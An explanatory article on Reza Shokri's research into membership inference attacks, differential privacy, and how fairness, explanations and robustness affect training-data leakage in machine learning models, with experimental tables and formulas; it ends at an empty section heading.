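# Reza Shokri on data privacy and trustworthy machine learning

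## What does Shokri mean by a privacy leak, and how does he measure it?

Reza Shokri is a computer scientist at the National University of Singapore who studies how much a machine learning model reveals about its training data. He works in trustworthy machine learning, which aims to build models that are private, fair, explainable and robust as well as accurate. He is best known for the membership inference attack on machine learning models, which uses a model to work out whether a particular record was in its training data.

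Shokri earned his doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, with a 2013 thesis on location privacy, and then moved towards machine learning. In a 2015 paper, he and Vitaly Shmatikov designed a method for several parties to train a model together by exchanging clipped, randomised updates instead of raw data. NUS School of Computing's *Professor Reza Shokri Honoured with ACM CCS Test-of-Time Award* reports that the paper won the award in 2025, and lists Google Research as his second affiliation. According to NUS's staff profile, *Reza Shokri*, he is a Dean's Chair Associate Professor and was a visiting research professor at Microsoft in 2023–2024. On his own page, *Reza Shokri*, he says he aims to measure privacy risks quantitatively and to resolve conflicts between privacy and the other "pillars of trust".

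*Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Strobel and Shokri, 2022) sets out this position in six pages of the magazine *IEEE Security & Privacy*. Martin Strobel was then Shokri's doctoral student. The article defines a leak, proposes a measure and illustrates it with a few earlier results, several of them Shokri's own, but it is not an exhaustive survey.

### Training, prediction and memorisation

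A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, an algorithm runs through a set of examples, compares the model's output with the right answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error, or loss. After training, users give the model new cases and receive predictions. Most of the experiments below use classifiers, which return a probability for each category. If a classifier gives the correct category a probability p, the usual loss is −log p, which is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 0.69 when p is 0.5.

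Training should teach a model patterns that also hold for new cases, but it can also reward fitting the peculiarities of single records. For example, a model that predicts a patient's main hospital procedure from their diagnoses may learn that a certain diagnosis usually leads to a certain operation. Its parameters may also carry traces of a single patient with a unique combination of diagnoses. Memorisation means retaining such individual details beyond the general pattern. In *Auditing Data Privacy for Machine Learning*, Shokri (2022) held that large models, including language models, memorise a significant amount about individual records.

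### Direct and indirect leakage

Strobel and Shokri define direct leakage as an untrusted party gaining access to the data itself, either during training or when users submit queries. Access control prevents this, as do trusted hardware, homomorphic encryption (computing on data without decrypting it) and secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute a joint result without revealing their inputs to one another.

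Indirect leakage is information about the training data that escapes through a model's outputs or parameters. Those safeguards don't stop it, because they hide the data during training but don't change the resulting model. Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) had already pointed out in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* that a model trained under encryption is as vulnerable to inference as a conventional one. An attacker with black-box access sees only the model's outputs, while white-box access also reveals its parameters.

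A model is meant to reveal some information. Shokri and colleagues give the example of a model whose training uncovers a strong correlation between visible traits and a genetic predisposition to a disease. Anyone can then infer something about a person's genome from their appearance. But the inference works equally well on people whose records were never in the dataset, and the model's creator could not prevent it by choosing a different sample. Shokri therefore separates the population patterns a model should reveal from the facts about individuals it should not. In his 2020 lecture slides, *Data Privacy in Machine Learning*, he defined leakage as inference about members of the training set "beyond what can be learned about its underlying distribution".

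Shokri's definition is deliberately narrow. If an insurer infers someone's illness from a correlation, that person may feel wronged whether or not their record helped to establish the correlation, but Shokri's definition does not count the inference as a leak. Contextual integrity, a view of privacy he takes up in later work, judges information flows by the norms of their setting and can count such a case as a privacy violation. The advantage of the narrower definition is that leakage can be measured, and a developer can reduce it without making the model useless.

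Membership can reveal something private even when the attacker already holds the record. Gaucher, Linder and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks*, cite the medical studies that gave rise to the technique in 2008. Those studies compared patients with a control group, so anyone who could tell that a person's genome was in the patient group learnt that person's diagnosis. They add that membership inference is the simplest meaningful privacy attack, so its success can point to worse problems, such as the reconstruction of whole records.

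### The two-worlds game

To turn the definition into something measurable, Strobel and Shokri imagine a game between a training algorithm and an adversary:

1. Train a model on a dataset that includes one person's record, x.
2. Remove x, keep everything else, and train another model in the same way.
3. Hand the adversary one of the two models without saying which.
4. Let the adversary study it and guess whether x was in the training set.

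If the adversary can do no better than guess at random whether record x was in the training data, the model leaks nothing specific to x. The model can learn population patterns from the other records whether or not x is included, so those patterns don't help the adversary distinguish the two cases. Any advantage over random guessing comes from x itself.

In his slides, Shokri lists this game and membership inference side by side as ways to quantify leakage. The game tests whether an adversary can tell apart two models whose training data differ by one record. In membership inference, which serves as a practical substitute for the game, a real attacker has a single model and a record and must decide whether that record was in the training set.

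The simplest membership inference attack uses the model's loss on a record. Models usually make smaller errors on their training records than on new ones, so the attacker labels a record a member of the training set if its loss is below a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, a record counts as a member if the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.9 (a loss of about 0.1), but not if it gives a probability of 0.5 (a loss of about 0.7). To choose the threshold, the attacker can train similar models on other data and compare their losses on members and non-members.

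Strobel and Shokri then define the average privacy risk of a model over a set of records X:

risk = max over A of (1/|X|) × Σ 1(A(s(x)) = m(x))

Here s(x) is the signal the attacker observes for record x, such as the loss. The true answer m(x) is 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member, and A is an attack that turns the signal into a guess. The term in the sum equals 1 when the guess is right and 0 otherwise, so the formula gives the share of correct guesses under the best available attack. X normally holds equal numbers of members and non-members, so random guessing scores 0.5. An experimenter can try only some attacks, so a measured 0.6 is evidence that the risk is at least about 0.6, but a measured 0.5 may only mean that nobody has tried a good enough attack.

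### Differential privacy

Differential privacy approaches the game from the defender's side. It is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a randomised algorithm outputs. A training algorithm M satisfies it with strength ε (epsilon) if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible models,

Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

The two datasets are the two worlds of the game. Let S be all the models that would lead the adversary to answer "x was in". By the inequality, the true positive rate (the share of members correctly flagged) can be at most e^ε times the false positive rate (the share of non-members wrongly flagged). With ε = 1 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack can catch more than about 0.27% of members. With ε = 8, the multiplier is nearly 3,000, and the guarantee rules out nothing at that false positive rate.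 Many practical versions also allow a small extra term, δ, on the right-hand side.

Developers obtain the guarantee by randomising the training, typically by adding noise to each parameter update, which makes the model less accurate. Murakonda and Shokri (2020), in *ML Privacy Meter*, stress that ε is a worst-case upper bound and that the practical risk may be much lower. An attack gives a lower bound, since whatever it extracts has certainly leaked, so the true risk lies somewhere between the two bounds.

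### The 2017 experiment

Shokri became known for an attack he developed at Cornell Tech with Marco Stronati, Congzheng Song and Shmatikov. They presented it at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2017. Their targets included models from Google Prediction API and Amazon ML, commercial services that trained a model on a customer's data without disclosing the model's type or structure. The attackers had only black-box access to the models.

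They trained "shadow models" to imitate the target, using similar data and, if the target was built with an online service, the same service. Because they had chosen each shadow model's training data, they could query it with records from inside and outside that data and label the outputs "in" or "out". They then trained an attack model on the labelled outputs to tell the two kinds apart. Finally, they queried the target with a record of interest and passed its output to the attack model, which classified it as "in" or "out".

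The datasets included a year of shopping histories, hospital stays in Texas, location check-ins in Bangkok, census records and images. For most datasets, the target model trained on 10,000 records. The table gives the results for Google's models. Precision is the share of records flagged as members that were members. Guessing would give 50%, since the test sets held equal numbers of members and non-members.

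| Dataset (number of classes) | Accuracy on training data | Accuracy on new data | Attack precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income (2) | 84.8% | 84.2% | 50.3% |
| Handwritten digits (10) | 98.4% | 92.8% | 51.7% |
| Purchases (2) | 99.9% | 98.4% | 50.5% |
| Purchases (10) | 99.9% | 86.6% | 55.0% |
| Purchases (50) | 100% | 69.3% | 86.0% |
| Purchases (100) | 99.9% | 65.9% | 93.5% |
| Bangkok locations (30) | 100% | 67.3% | 67.8% |
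| Texas hospital stays (100) | 66.8% | 51.7% | 65.7% |

Shokri and colleagues report their main result as a median accuracy of 94% against Google's purchase model and 74% against Amazon's. These figures are median precision across the 100 classes, and the attack caught nearly every member. The attack also worked without any real data. When the team trained shadow models on synthetic records, which they generated by querying the target model, precision against Google's model was still 89.6%, but the attack found only about half of the members.

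In the purchase rows, the attack goes from useless to very precise as overfitting increases, with the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data widening from 1.5 to 34 percentage points. However, the number of classes also rises, and more classes give the attacker more information. The most overfitted model, one of the Amazon models, had a gap of almost 50 points against Google's 34, but median precision against it was 84%, ten points lower than against Google's. The team concluded that a model's type and structure matter too. Shokri's later work with Milad Nasr and Amir Houmansadr found substantial leakage through the parameters of models that generalised well, so good accuracy on new data does not prove that a model protects privacy.

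Reducing overfitting weakened the attack. On a purchase model the team trained locally, a moderate penalty on large parameters raised accuracy on new data from 66% to 72% and cut the attack's accuracy from 92% to 77%. Returning only the top label, with no probabilities, cut it to 66%, still well above chance. Song, Shokri and Mittal (2019) note in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* that an attack using only a threshold on the model's confidence is nearly as accurate as one using a neural network built through shadow training.

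### The objection to average accuracy

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argued in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers had been evaluating these attacks wrongly. Average accuracy weights false positives and false negatives equally and averages an attack's success over everyone, so it can hide a severe risk to a few people.

Suppose there are 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. A scattershot attack flags 600 members and 400 non-members. It is right about the 600 members it flags and the 600 non-members it doesn't, so 1,200 of its 2,000 answers are correct, or 60%. A selective attack flags 200 members and no non-members. It is right about those 200 members and all 1,000 non-members, which is also 60%. Strobel and Shokri's formula therefore gives both attacks a score of 0.6, even though two in five of the scattershot attack's flags are wrong, while the selective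 attack exposes 200 people without error. The difference appears only in the separate true and false positive rates, which are 60% and 40% for the scattershot attack and 20% and 0% for the selective one.

False positives matter even more in practice, where members are rare. The precision and coverage of the 2017 attack on Google's 100-class purchase model imply that it wrongly flagged about 7% of non-members. If the attack had the same error rates on a million shoppers, of whom 10,000 were in the training set, only about one in eight of its flags would be correct.

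Carlini and colleagues demonstrated the problem on an image classifier that was 92% accurate on new pictures. A loss-threshold attack on it was right 60% of the time on average, but only 48% of the time on the 1% of images with the lowest loss, where its membership predictions should have been most reliable. Some images are so easy that the model does well on them whether or not they were in its training set.

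Their remedy sets a separate standard for each record. They train many models with the record and many without it, fit a bell curve to the confidence of each group, and check which curve better fits the target model's output. This comes close to playing the two-worlds game literally. On the same kind of classifier, their version of the 2017 attack had an average accuracy of 59.6% and identified 0.3% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. The new attack's average accuracy was only about four points higher, at 63.8%, but it identified 8.4% of members at the same false positive rate, 28 times as many.

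The objection applies more to the formula than to the idea behind it. The two-worlds game concerns one particular person, and differential privacy bounds the worst case. Strobel and Shokri introduce averaging only when they sum over X. Shokri had also partly addressed the objection already. The auditing tool that Murakonda and Shokri released in 2020 plotted true positive rates against false positive rates and gave each record a risk score, and they wrote that a successful attack needs many true positives and few false ones. But they still summarized a model's overall risk as the area under that curve, which is another average. Carlini and colleagues calculate that an attack able to identify 0.1% of members with certainty, and no one else, would have an area of about 51%, compared with 50% for guessing.

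Their standard has since become the usual one, according to *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025). *Membership Inference via Pairwise Likelihood Ratios* (2026) applies it to auditing, where an attack that discriminates well on average may still be unsuitable if most of its positive findings are unsupported. The 2022 article's experimental results all come from threshold attacks, and the measure it defines is an average. These results can show that a change in training makes a model leak more overall, but not how many people an attacker could pick out with confidence.

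## Do fairness, explanations and robustness cost privacy?

In their 2022 article, Strobel and Shokri argue that making a model fairer, easier to explain or harder to fool can also make it reveal more about its training data. Fairness constraints and defences against manipulated inputs can give individual training records more influence over the model, which increases memorisation. Explanations don't change the model, but they give an attacker another signal to work with. Defences against corrupted training data, however, seem to help privacy. The attacks behind these claims date from 2019 and 2020, and Shokri and his co-authors ran them on decision trees and neural networks that are small by 2026 standards.

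### Fairness

Suppose a lender's model rejects 30 of 100 qualified applicants in one group and 10 of 100 in another. Its false negative rates are 0.30 and 0.10, a gap of 0.20. A fairness rule called equal opportunity limits this gap to a chosen value δ:

|Pr(rejected | qualified, group 1) − Pr(rejected | qualified, group 2)| ≤ δ

The lender's model meets the rule for δ = 0.20 but not for δ = 0.05. A stricter rule, equalised odds, also applies the same limit to unqualified applicants whom the model wrongly accepts. Strobel and Shokri explain fairness using equal opportunity, but the experiment they rely on enforced equalised odds.

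In that experiment, from *On the Privacy Risks of Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), Chang and Shokri compared ordinary decision trees with fair ones. Their fairness algorithm retrains the tree with different penalties for different errors until the groups' error rates match on the training data. They then ran a loss-threshold attack with a separate threshold for each combination of group and true label. The table gives the attack's accuracy on the "unprivileged" subgroup, the people for whom the ordinary tree is less accurate than for people with the same label in the other group. Guessing would score 50%.

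| Dataset (protected attribute) | Ordinary tree | Fair tree |
|---|---|---|
| Law school (race) | 71.1% | 81.8% |
| Law school (gender) | 72.4% | 78.8% |
| COMPAS reoffending records (race) | 61.1% | 64.8% |
| COMPAS reoffending records (gender) | 56.9% | 59.1% |
| Bank marketing (age) | 61.1% | 64.4% |

Leakage rose in all five cases. Strobel and Shokri reproduce only the first, which shows the largest rise, and describe it as a risk to the "qualified unprivileged group". But in Chang and Shokri's data, that subgroup is the students with the negative label in the larger racial group, which makes up 84% of the records, so the result doesn't show that fairness exposed a racial minority.

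Chang and Shokri attribute the privacy loss to memorisation. When a subgroup is small or hard to learn, a model can equalise error rates on the training data by memorising the subgroup's records instead of finding a pattern in them. The law school figures fit this account. The fair tree's accuracy on the exposed subgroup rose from 43.4% to 54.3% on training records, but only from 10.8% to 11.8% on new ones, so these students lost some privacy with almost no benefit to people like them. The fairness gap fell from 0.236 to 0.002 on the training data, but only from 0.165 to 0.112 on new data, and mostly because predictions for the other racial group got worse.

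The team also measured memorisation directly on synthetic data, by comparing a model's loss on a record with and without that record in the training set. The exposed subgroup had only about 50 of the 2,500 records. The fairness constraint doubled the model's memorisation of them, and for one record the attack's success rose from 63% to 93%.

Some of the fair trees' extra leakage may come from the training method, though, and not from fairness. The fairness algorithm produces a randomised classifier instead of a single tree, and this classifier fitted the training data better overall. On the COMPAS records, with race as the protected attribute, training accuracy rose from 72% to 79%, and a constraint alone wouldn't normally improve a model's fit. The law school result for gender also suggests that the method contributes. The ordinary tree had a gap of only 0.035, so it had little unfairness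 to remove, yet the attack's accuracy still rose by more than six points. Chang and Shokri suspect that the subgroup was too small for the model to learn a general pattern.

Two of their own tests on synthetic data show that fairness need not increase leakage:

- **Equal opportunity:** Enforcing this rule left the attack's accuracy on the exposed subgroup at about 60.5%. The subgroup had negative labels, and equal opportunity constrains errors only on positive ones, so the model had no reason to fit these records more closely.
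- **Post-processing:** Adjusting the predictions of a finished model cut the attack's accuracy from 63.9% to 55%. But it achieved fairness by levelling down. Training accuracy for the better-served group with the same label fell from 85.6% to 48.4%, and accuracy for the exposed subgroup did not improve on the training data.

A developer can therefore have both fairness and privacy by accepting a less accurate model, so the conflict is between fairness, privacy and accuracy. Watson (2026) describes this three-way conflict in *From Statistical Disclosure Control to Fair AI*, and adds that researchers have concentrated on privacy and usefulness and neglected fairness.

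### When private training is unfair

Privacy can also reduce fairness. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019), in *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, found that training with differential privacy reduces accuracy most for small groups. In one test, they trained a network to recognise handwritten digits after cutting the number of 8s from 5,851 to 500. Ordinary training reached 97% accuracy on 8s and 99% on 2s. With differential privacy, at an ε of 6.23, accuracy fell to 77% on 8s and 98% on 2s.

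The method they tested adds noise to each parameter update and also limits, or "clips", how much any one example can contribute to it. A typical batch of 256 images held only two or three 8s, so each one mattered a lot for learning the digit. The 8s also produced larger corrections than other digits, so clipping removed more of their influence. With clipping but no noise, the model still reached 93% accuracy on 8s, so most of the damage came from combining the two. The researchers found similar effects in classifying the gender of darker-skinned faces and the sentiment of tweets in African-American English. A group's size didn't determine the outcome on its own, since in a test on wildlife photographs the private model recognised reptiles well even though they were relatively rare.

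*Differential Privacy has Bounded Impact on Fairness in Classification* (2022) is a partial reply. Its title indicates a limit on how much unfairness private training can add, but such a limit could still allow a large loss for a class of 500 examples.

Randomness in training complicates all such comparisons. Shokri, Ganesh, Chang and Strobel studied its effect on fairness scores in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (2023). If two runs of the same algorithm can differ in fairness, a difference between one private model and one ordinary model may be due to chance rather than a trade-off. Chang and Shokri reduced this problem by averaging their decision-tree results over 20 runs.

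### Is the fairness trade-off fundamental?

Strobel and Shokri call only the fairness trade-off "fundamental". For theoretical support, they cite a 2019 paper by Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues. *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness* reports that differential privacy sometimes rules out exactly equal error rates, even for an algorithm that knows the whole population. It also gives an efficient algorithm that is private, useful and approximately fair with high probability. Strobel and Shokri include the word "exactly" when they describe the impossibility result in their 2022 article, but leave out that qualification in their conclusion.

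The proof also had a gap, which Agarwal identified in *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Privacy in Machine Learning*. The classifier that was supposed to be unfair in the key example in fact satisfies equal opportunity. Agarwal then proved a stronger theorem, which also covers approximate fairness. If an algorithm satisfies pure differential privacy (the version without the term δ) and always produces a fair classifier, it can only produce classifiers that give everyone the same answer.

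The proof has three steps:

1. Under pure differential privacy, a classifier that has some chance of emerging from one dataset must have some chance of emerging from any neighbouring dataset. Repeating the step extends this to every dataset.
2. If the algorithm guarantees fairness, each classifier it might produce must therefore be fair in every possible population.
3. Any classifier that accepts some people and rejects others is unfair in some population. For example, nearly everyone it rejects might be a qualified member of one group, and nearly everyone it accepts an unqualified member of another.

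The theorem holds for every finite ε, including values far too large to protect anyone in practice, so it doesn't show how much privacy must be given up for a given amount of fairness. It depends on requiring that an algorithm have no chance of an unfair result, even in populations that may never occur. Agarwal acknowledges that the theorem might not apply to an algorithm that is fair only with high probability, or that has to work only on realistic populations. The positive result by Cummings and colleagues is for an algorithm that is fair with high probability.

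*Differentially Private Fair Learning* (Jagielski and colleagues, 2019) presents two algorithms that combine differential privacy and equalised odds. Chang and Shokri object that these algorithms protect a person's sensitive attribute, such as race, but not their membership of the training set, and that accuracy drops significantly. Calling the trade-off "fundamental" is thus accurate for perfect guarantees, but its size in ordinary use depends on the data, the fairness rule and the training method.

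### Explanations

Many explanation tools score each feature of an input by how much it influenced the prediction. A common score is the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if the feature changed very slightly. *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations* (Shokri, Strobel and Zick, 2019) showed that these scores can reveal whether an input was in the training data, even if the model gives out no probabilities.

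Training tends to push a model's decision boundary, where its answer switches from one class to another, away from the training records. Small changes to a training record therefore barely affect the output, and its attributions stay close to zero. New records more often lie near the boundary, where small changes affect the output more and the attributions vary more. The attack adds up the squared distances of a record's attributions from their mean and flags the record as a member of the training set if the sum is below a threshold. For example, attributions of 0.1, −0.1 and 0 give a sum of 0.02, while 2, −1 and −1 give 6.

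The team ran this attack 100 times on each of six datasets. It succeeded on shopping histories and Texas hospital stays, where the models were 100% and 98% accurate on training data but 75% and 52% accurate on new data. It failed on two image datasets because gradients differ widely from one image to the next. On census records and a dataset of diabetic patients, neither this attack nor one based on the loss did better than guessing. Those models hardly overfitted, and their records had relatively few features.

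An attack that combined the model's loss, prediction and explanation also did no better than the strongest of the three alone, so the explanation added nothing when the attacker already knew the loss. Gradient explanations therefore add privacy risk mainly when a service hides its probabilities or the attacker doesn't know a record's correct label. In those cases, an explanation can undo the protection that hiding the probabilities was meant to provide.

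Attacks on LIME and SmoothGrad, which explain a prediction by querying the model on many altered versions of an input, did no better than guessing. Shokri and colleagues caution that these explanations may be private because they describe the model's behaviour badly, since the altered inputs may look unlike any real data. Other tools explain a prediction by showing the training records that influenced it most. This discloses records outright, and for data with many features the team could reconstruct almost the entire training set. Minorities were at higher risk because unusual records have more influence.

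Strobel and Shokri conclude only that some existing methods are vulnerable, and this cautious claim has held up. *Explaining the Model, Protecting Your Data* (2024) reports new privacy violations from feature attributions. The study was designed to find attacks that identify specific members with few false positives, which the earlier experiments could not show because they measured average accuracy. *DeepLeak* (2026) credits Shokri and his co-authors with first showing that explanations leak membership, and describes later attacks that use explanations to reconstruct faces, infer race and gender, and recover the private inputs of users of commercial machine learning services.

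### Explanations with differential privacy

Shokri also worked on a remedy, presented in *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020). It builds on explanations like LIME's, which fit a simple linear model to a complex model's behaviour around a single case. Fitting the linear model requires example records, often taken from the training data. The algorithm adds noise at each step of the fitting so that no single example can affect the explanation much.

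With m examples, one record can shift each step by an amount proportional to 1/m, so a larger set needs less noise. The team proved an upper bound on the explanation's error that is roughly proportional to √n/(mε), where n is the number of features. Doubling the number of examples roughly halves the bound, and halving ε for stronger privacy roughly doubles it.

Each new explanation weakens the privacy guarantee further, which is a serious problem for a service that answers thousands of queries. Patel and colleagues reduce this privacy loss by reusing explanations already released. Similar cases should have similar explanations, so their algorithm can start from the explanation of a similar earlier case and needs fewer noisy steps. Another version answers new queries using only released information, with no additional privacy loss.

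The method mainly protects the example records and only moderately strengthens protection for the rest of the training data. Also training the underlying model privately makes the explanations worse. Developers must still trade explanation quality for privacy, but they can now choose how much to trade and know what privacy guarantee they get.

### Robustness to manipulated inputs

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly to make a model give the wrong answer. The usual defence, adversarial training, looks for the most damaging small change to each training image and teaches the model to classify the altered image correctly. Instead of the average loss L on the training images, adversarial training minimises the average of

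max over r in S of L(f(x + r), y)

where f is the model, x an image, y its correct label and S the set of permitted changes. The defence can enforce this only around training images. Each of them now shapes the model's behaviour across a whole neighbourhood, which gives it more influence and makes it easier to detect.

Song, Shokri and Mittal tested six defences in *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples*. The table shows results for the best-known method under the more successful of two membership attacks. "Regularised" training adds a penalty for treating normal and altered images differently.

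| Dataset and training | Accuracy on new images | Accuracy on altered new images | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary | 95.0% | 0% | 57.4% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, adversarial | 87.3% | 46.6% | 75.7% |
| Yale faces, ordinary | 98.3% | 2.9% | 55.9% |
| Yale faces, adversarial | 96.7% | 77.6% | 68.8% |
| Yale faces, adversarial and regularised | 94.8% | 88.5% | 63.1% |
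| Fashion-MNIST clothing, ordinary | 92.2% | 4.1% | 57.1% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, adversarial | 90.9% | 68.1% | 64.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing, adversarial and regularised | 87.0% | 78.7% | 51.5% |

Adversarial training increased leakage on all three datasets. On CIFAR-10, leakage also grew with the strength of the defence. Attack accuracy was 66.5% when the model was trained to resist changes of up to 2/255 of the brightness range, and 75.7% at 8/255. Attack accuracy also rose on non-image data, from 55.4% to 60.1% for a model that recognised people's activities from smartphone sensors.

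The regularised clothing model is the best evidence that robustness and privacy don't have to conflict. It resisted altered images better than the other two clothing models, one of which was undefended, and leaked less than either. However, it lost about five percentage points of accuracy on ordinary images. The robust models leaked largely because their robustness didn't carry over to new data. On CIFAR-10, the adversarially trained model correctly classified 96% of altered training images but only 47% of altered new ones, and a membership attack can exploit that difference.

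Three of the six defences are designed to prove that no small change to an input can alter the model's answer. All three increased leakage on the face dataset, in one case to 76.1%, but none did so on the clothing dataset, where the models fitted even their training data poorly. When the team applied one of these defences to a fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images, a set small enough for the network to fit, it also increased leakage.

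Song, Shokri and Mittal leave open whether future defences must have the same weakness, and Strobel and Shokri repeat this caution in 2022.

### Robustness to poisoned training data

In a poisoning attack, someone corrupts part of the training data to change what the model learns. Strobel and Shokri are cautiously optimistic that privacy and robustness to these attacks support each other. A model that hardly changes when one record changes is difficult to poison with that record and reveals little about it. They also point out that methods from robust statistics, which limit the effect of outliers, have proved good starting points for differentially private algorithms. Unlike the other three cases, this one rests on theory, and they don't test it with a membership attack.

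A differential privacy guarantee that protects individuals well may do little against an organised poisoning attack, because it limits the effect of one record and a poisoner may control many. Applying the guarantee once for each changed record turns the factor e^ε into e^(kε) for k records. With ε = 1, one poisoned record can make a given outcome at most 2.7 times as likely, but ten records raise the limit to about 22,000 times.

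Some defences against poisoning instead detect and discard outliers. This could bring back the fairness problem, since genuine records from a small group can also look like outliers, and a model trained without them will work badly for that group.

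## Can an audit show what data a model was trained on?

The experiments on fairness, explanations and robustness used membership inference to compare training methods. Shokri also wants developers to check their own models with these attacks. The abstract of Shokri's talk *Tracing Data in AI* describes membership inference as the "core engine" for three tasks: measuring the privacy risk of training on personal data, estimating how much of someone's data a developer used, and finding traces of training data in text generated by a language model.

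A developer knows which records its model trained on, so it can count how often an attack is wrong. An author or newspaper that suspects a company of using its work usually has access only to the finished model, so the same attack provides much weaker evidence.

### How ML Privacy Meter works

Murakonda and Shokri built ML Privacy Meter for people who hold the training data. Shokri's 2021 slides on the tool show three inputs: the trained model, its training data, and population data, which are similar records from outside the training set. As Murakonda and Shokri describe it, the audit has four steps:

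1. Simulate attackers with different access. Some use only the model's predictions or its loss on a record, while others also use its parameters.
2. Have each attacker give every record a risk score, which expresses how strongly the attacker believes the record was in the training set.
3. Compare the scores of members and non-members. The further apart they are, the more the model leaks.
4. Plot each attacker's true positive rate against its false positive rate, and report the overall risk, the most exposed records and any differences between classes.

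The black-box attacker represents an ordinary user of an online service. The white-box attacker could be an untrusted company hosting the model, or the central server when several parties train a model together. If a hospital's model leaks only through its parameters, the hospital could answer queries but keep the parameters private. If the model also leaks through its predictions, the developer can reduce overfitting, resample the data or train with differential privacy, and then repeat the audit. Privacy Meter now also covers regression, computer vision and language models, according to its entry in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI.

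### What an audit adds to a guarantee

Training with differential privacy puts an upper limit on leakage, but its parameter ε is hard to interpret. The 2022 ICML tutorial *Quantitative Reasoning About Data Privacy in Machine Learning*, which Shokri helped teach, illustrates this with two questions. Does ε = 5 stop others from working out that a patient took part in a cancer study? Does ε = 10 stop a model trained on someone's emails from leaking their credit card number?

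For the cancer study, let a be the share of members an attack correctly flags and b the share of non-members it correctly clears. Pure differential privacy limits both:

a ≤ e^ε × (1 − b) and b ≤ e^ε × (1 − a)

Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

(a + b)/2 ≤ e^ε / (1 + e^ε)

The left-hand side is the attack's balanced accuracy, its share of correct answers when members and non-members are equally common. The limit is about 73% at ε = 1 and 99.3% at ε = 5, so ε = 5 doesn't rule out an attacker who identifies participants almost every time. How certain an attacker can become also depends on what they knew beforehand. At ε = 5, someone who initially sees a 1% chance that the patient took part can end up at most 60% sure. *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) accounts for this by giving each record only some probability of entering the training set.

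With ε = 10, training on an email that contains the credit card number can make a correct guess of that number at most about 22,000 times as likely. If the attacker must guess nine digits, the chance of success rises from one in a billion to at most one in 45,000. But if the guarantee covers one email at a time and the number appears in two, the limit on that chance rises to 49%.

An audit uses an attack on the model to find a lower bound on ε. If the attack reaches a balanced accuracy of A, then ε must be at least ln(A/(1 − A)). An accuracy of 80% implies an ε of at least about 1.4, so a developer who claimed ε = 1 must have made a mistake. Rossi, Marek and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* that audits can reveal errors in both the mathematics and the code.

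Low false positive rates can give a much tighter bound. For the attack by Carlini and colleagues, the average accuracy of 63.8% implies an ε of only 0.6 or more. Its true positive rate of 8.4% at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a ratio of 84, implies an ε of at least 4.4. (These figures ignore sampling error and the extra term δ.)

Murakonda and Shokri propose using audits to choose ε. A developer would train models at several values of ε, attack each model, and pick a value that keeps the measured risk low without losing too much accuracy. They expect this to produce more accurate models than relying on the guarantee alone.

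The weakness of this proposal is that an attack may fail only because it is weak. If the best attack on a model with ε = 8 reaches 55% accuracy, the guarantee still allows a better attack to reach 99.97%. Attackers can also keep copies of a released model and try better methods years later. An audit can therefore show that a setting is unsafe, but passing one doesn't make a weak guarantee safe. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (2024) describes pitfalls in testing defences that have no formal guarantee.

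### A stronger attack at lower cost

Shokri's later work shows how much a weak attack can miss. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) introduced the robust membership inference attack (RMIA). Like LiRA, the attack by Carlini and colleagues, RMIA uses reference models, which an auditor trains on similar data to learn how easy a record is to predict. RMIA also compares the record with many others from the population.

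Suppose the target model gives the correct label of record x a probability of 0.9, while the reference models average 0.6. The ratio is 1.5. For another record, z, the figures are 0.8 and 0.7, a ratio of 1.14. Record x has gained more than z, which is evidence that the target trained on x. RMIA repeats this comparison with many records z:

score(x) = share of records z for which [Pr(x|θ)/Pr(x)] / [Pr(z|θ)/Pr(z)] ≥ γ

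Here θ is the target model, Pr(x|θ) is the probability it gives to x's correct label, Pr(x) is the average over reference models, and γ is a margin of at least 1. The attack flags x if its score exceeds a threshold. With γ = 1, requiring x to have a higher ratio than 95% of the other records gives an expected false positive rate of 5%. The comparison also prevents a common error when the target model is more confident than the reference models about everything, because the ratios for x and z both rise and x gains no advantage.

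The "offline" version takes less computation than the "online" version, which needs new reference models trained with each target record. Offline, none of the reference models has trained on the target record, so an auditor can reuse them for every record. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 photographs, averaged over ten target models. AUC, the area under the curve of true against false positive rates, is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 50%.

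| Reference models | LiRA, AUC | RMIA, AUC | LiRA, members caught at 0.01% false positives | RMIA, members caught at 0.01% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, offline | 53.2% | 68.6% | 0.48% | 1.19% |
| 4, offline | 54.6% | 71.0% | 0.97% | 2.91% |
| 127, offline | 55.2% | 71.7% | 1.37% | 4.18% |
| 254, online | 72.0% | 72.3% | 3.39% | 4.31% |

An auditor testing the same models with one reference model would have found almost no leakage with LiRA but a clear leak with RMIA. However, Zarifzadeh and colleagues report that offline LiRA performed much worse in their tests than Carlini and colleagues had found, even with the original code. With 254 reference models, the two attacks have almost the same AUC, and LiRA's is slightly higher on the CIFAR-100 photographs. RMIA's main advantage is therefore needing far fewer reference models. Melis et al. (2025) include both attacks in PrivacyGuard,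 an open-source auditing framework in Facebook Research's code repository.

### Auditing synthetic text

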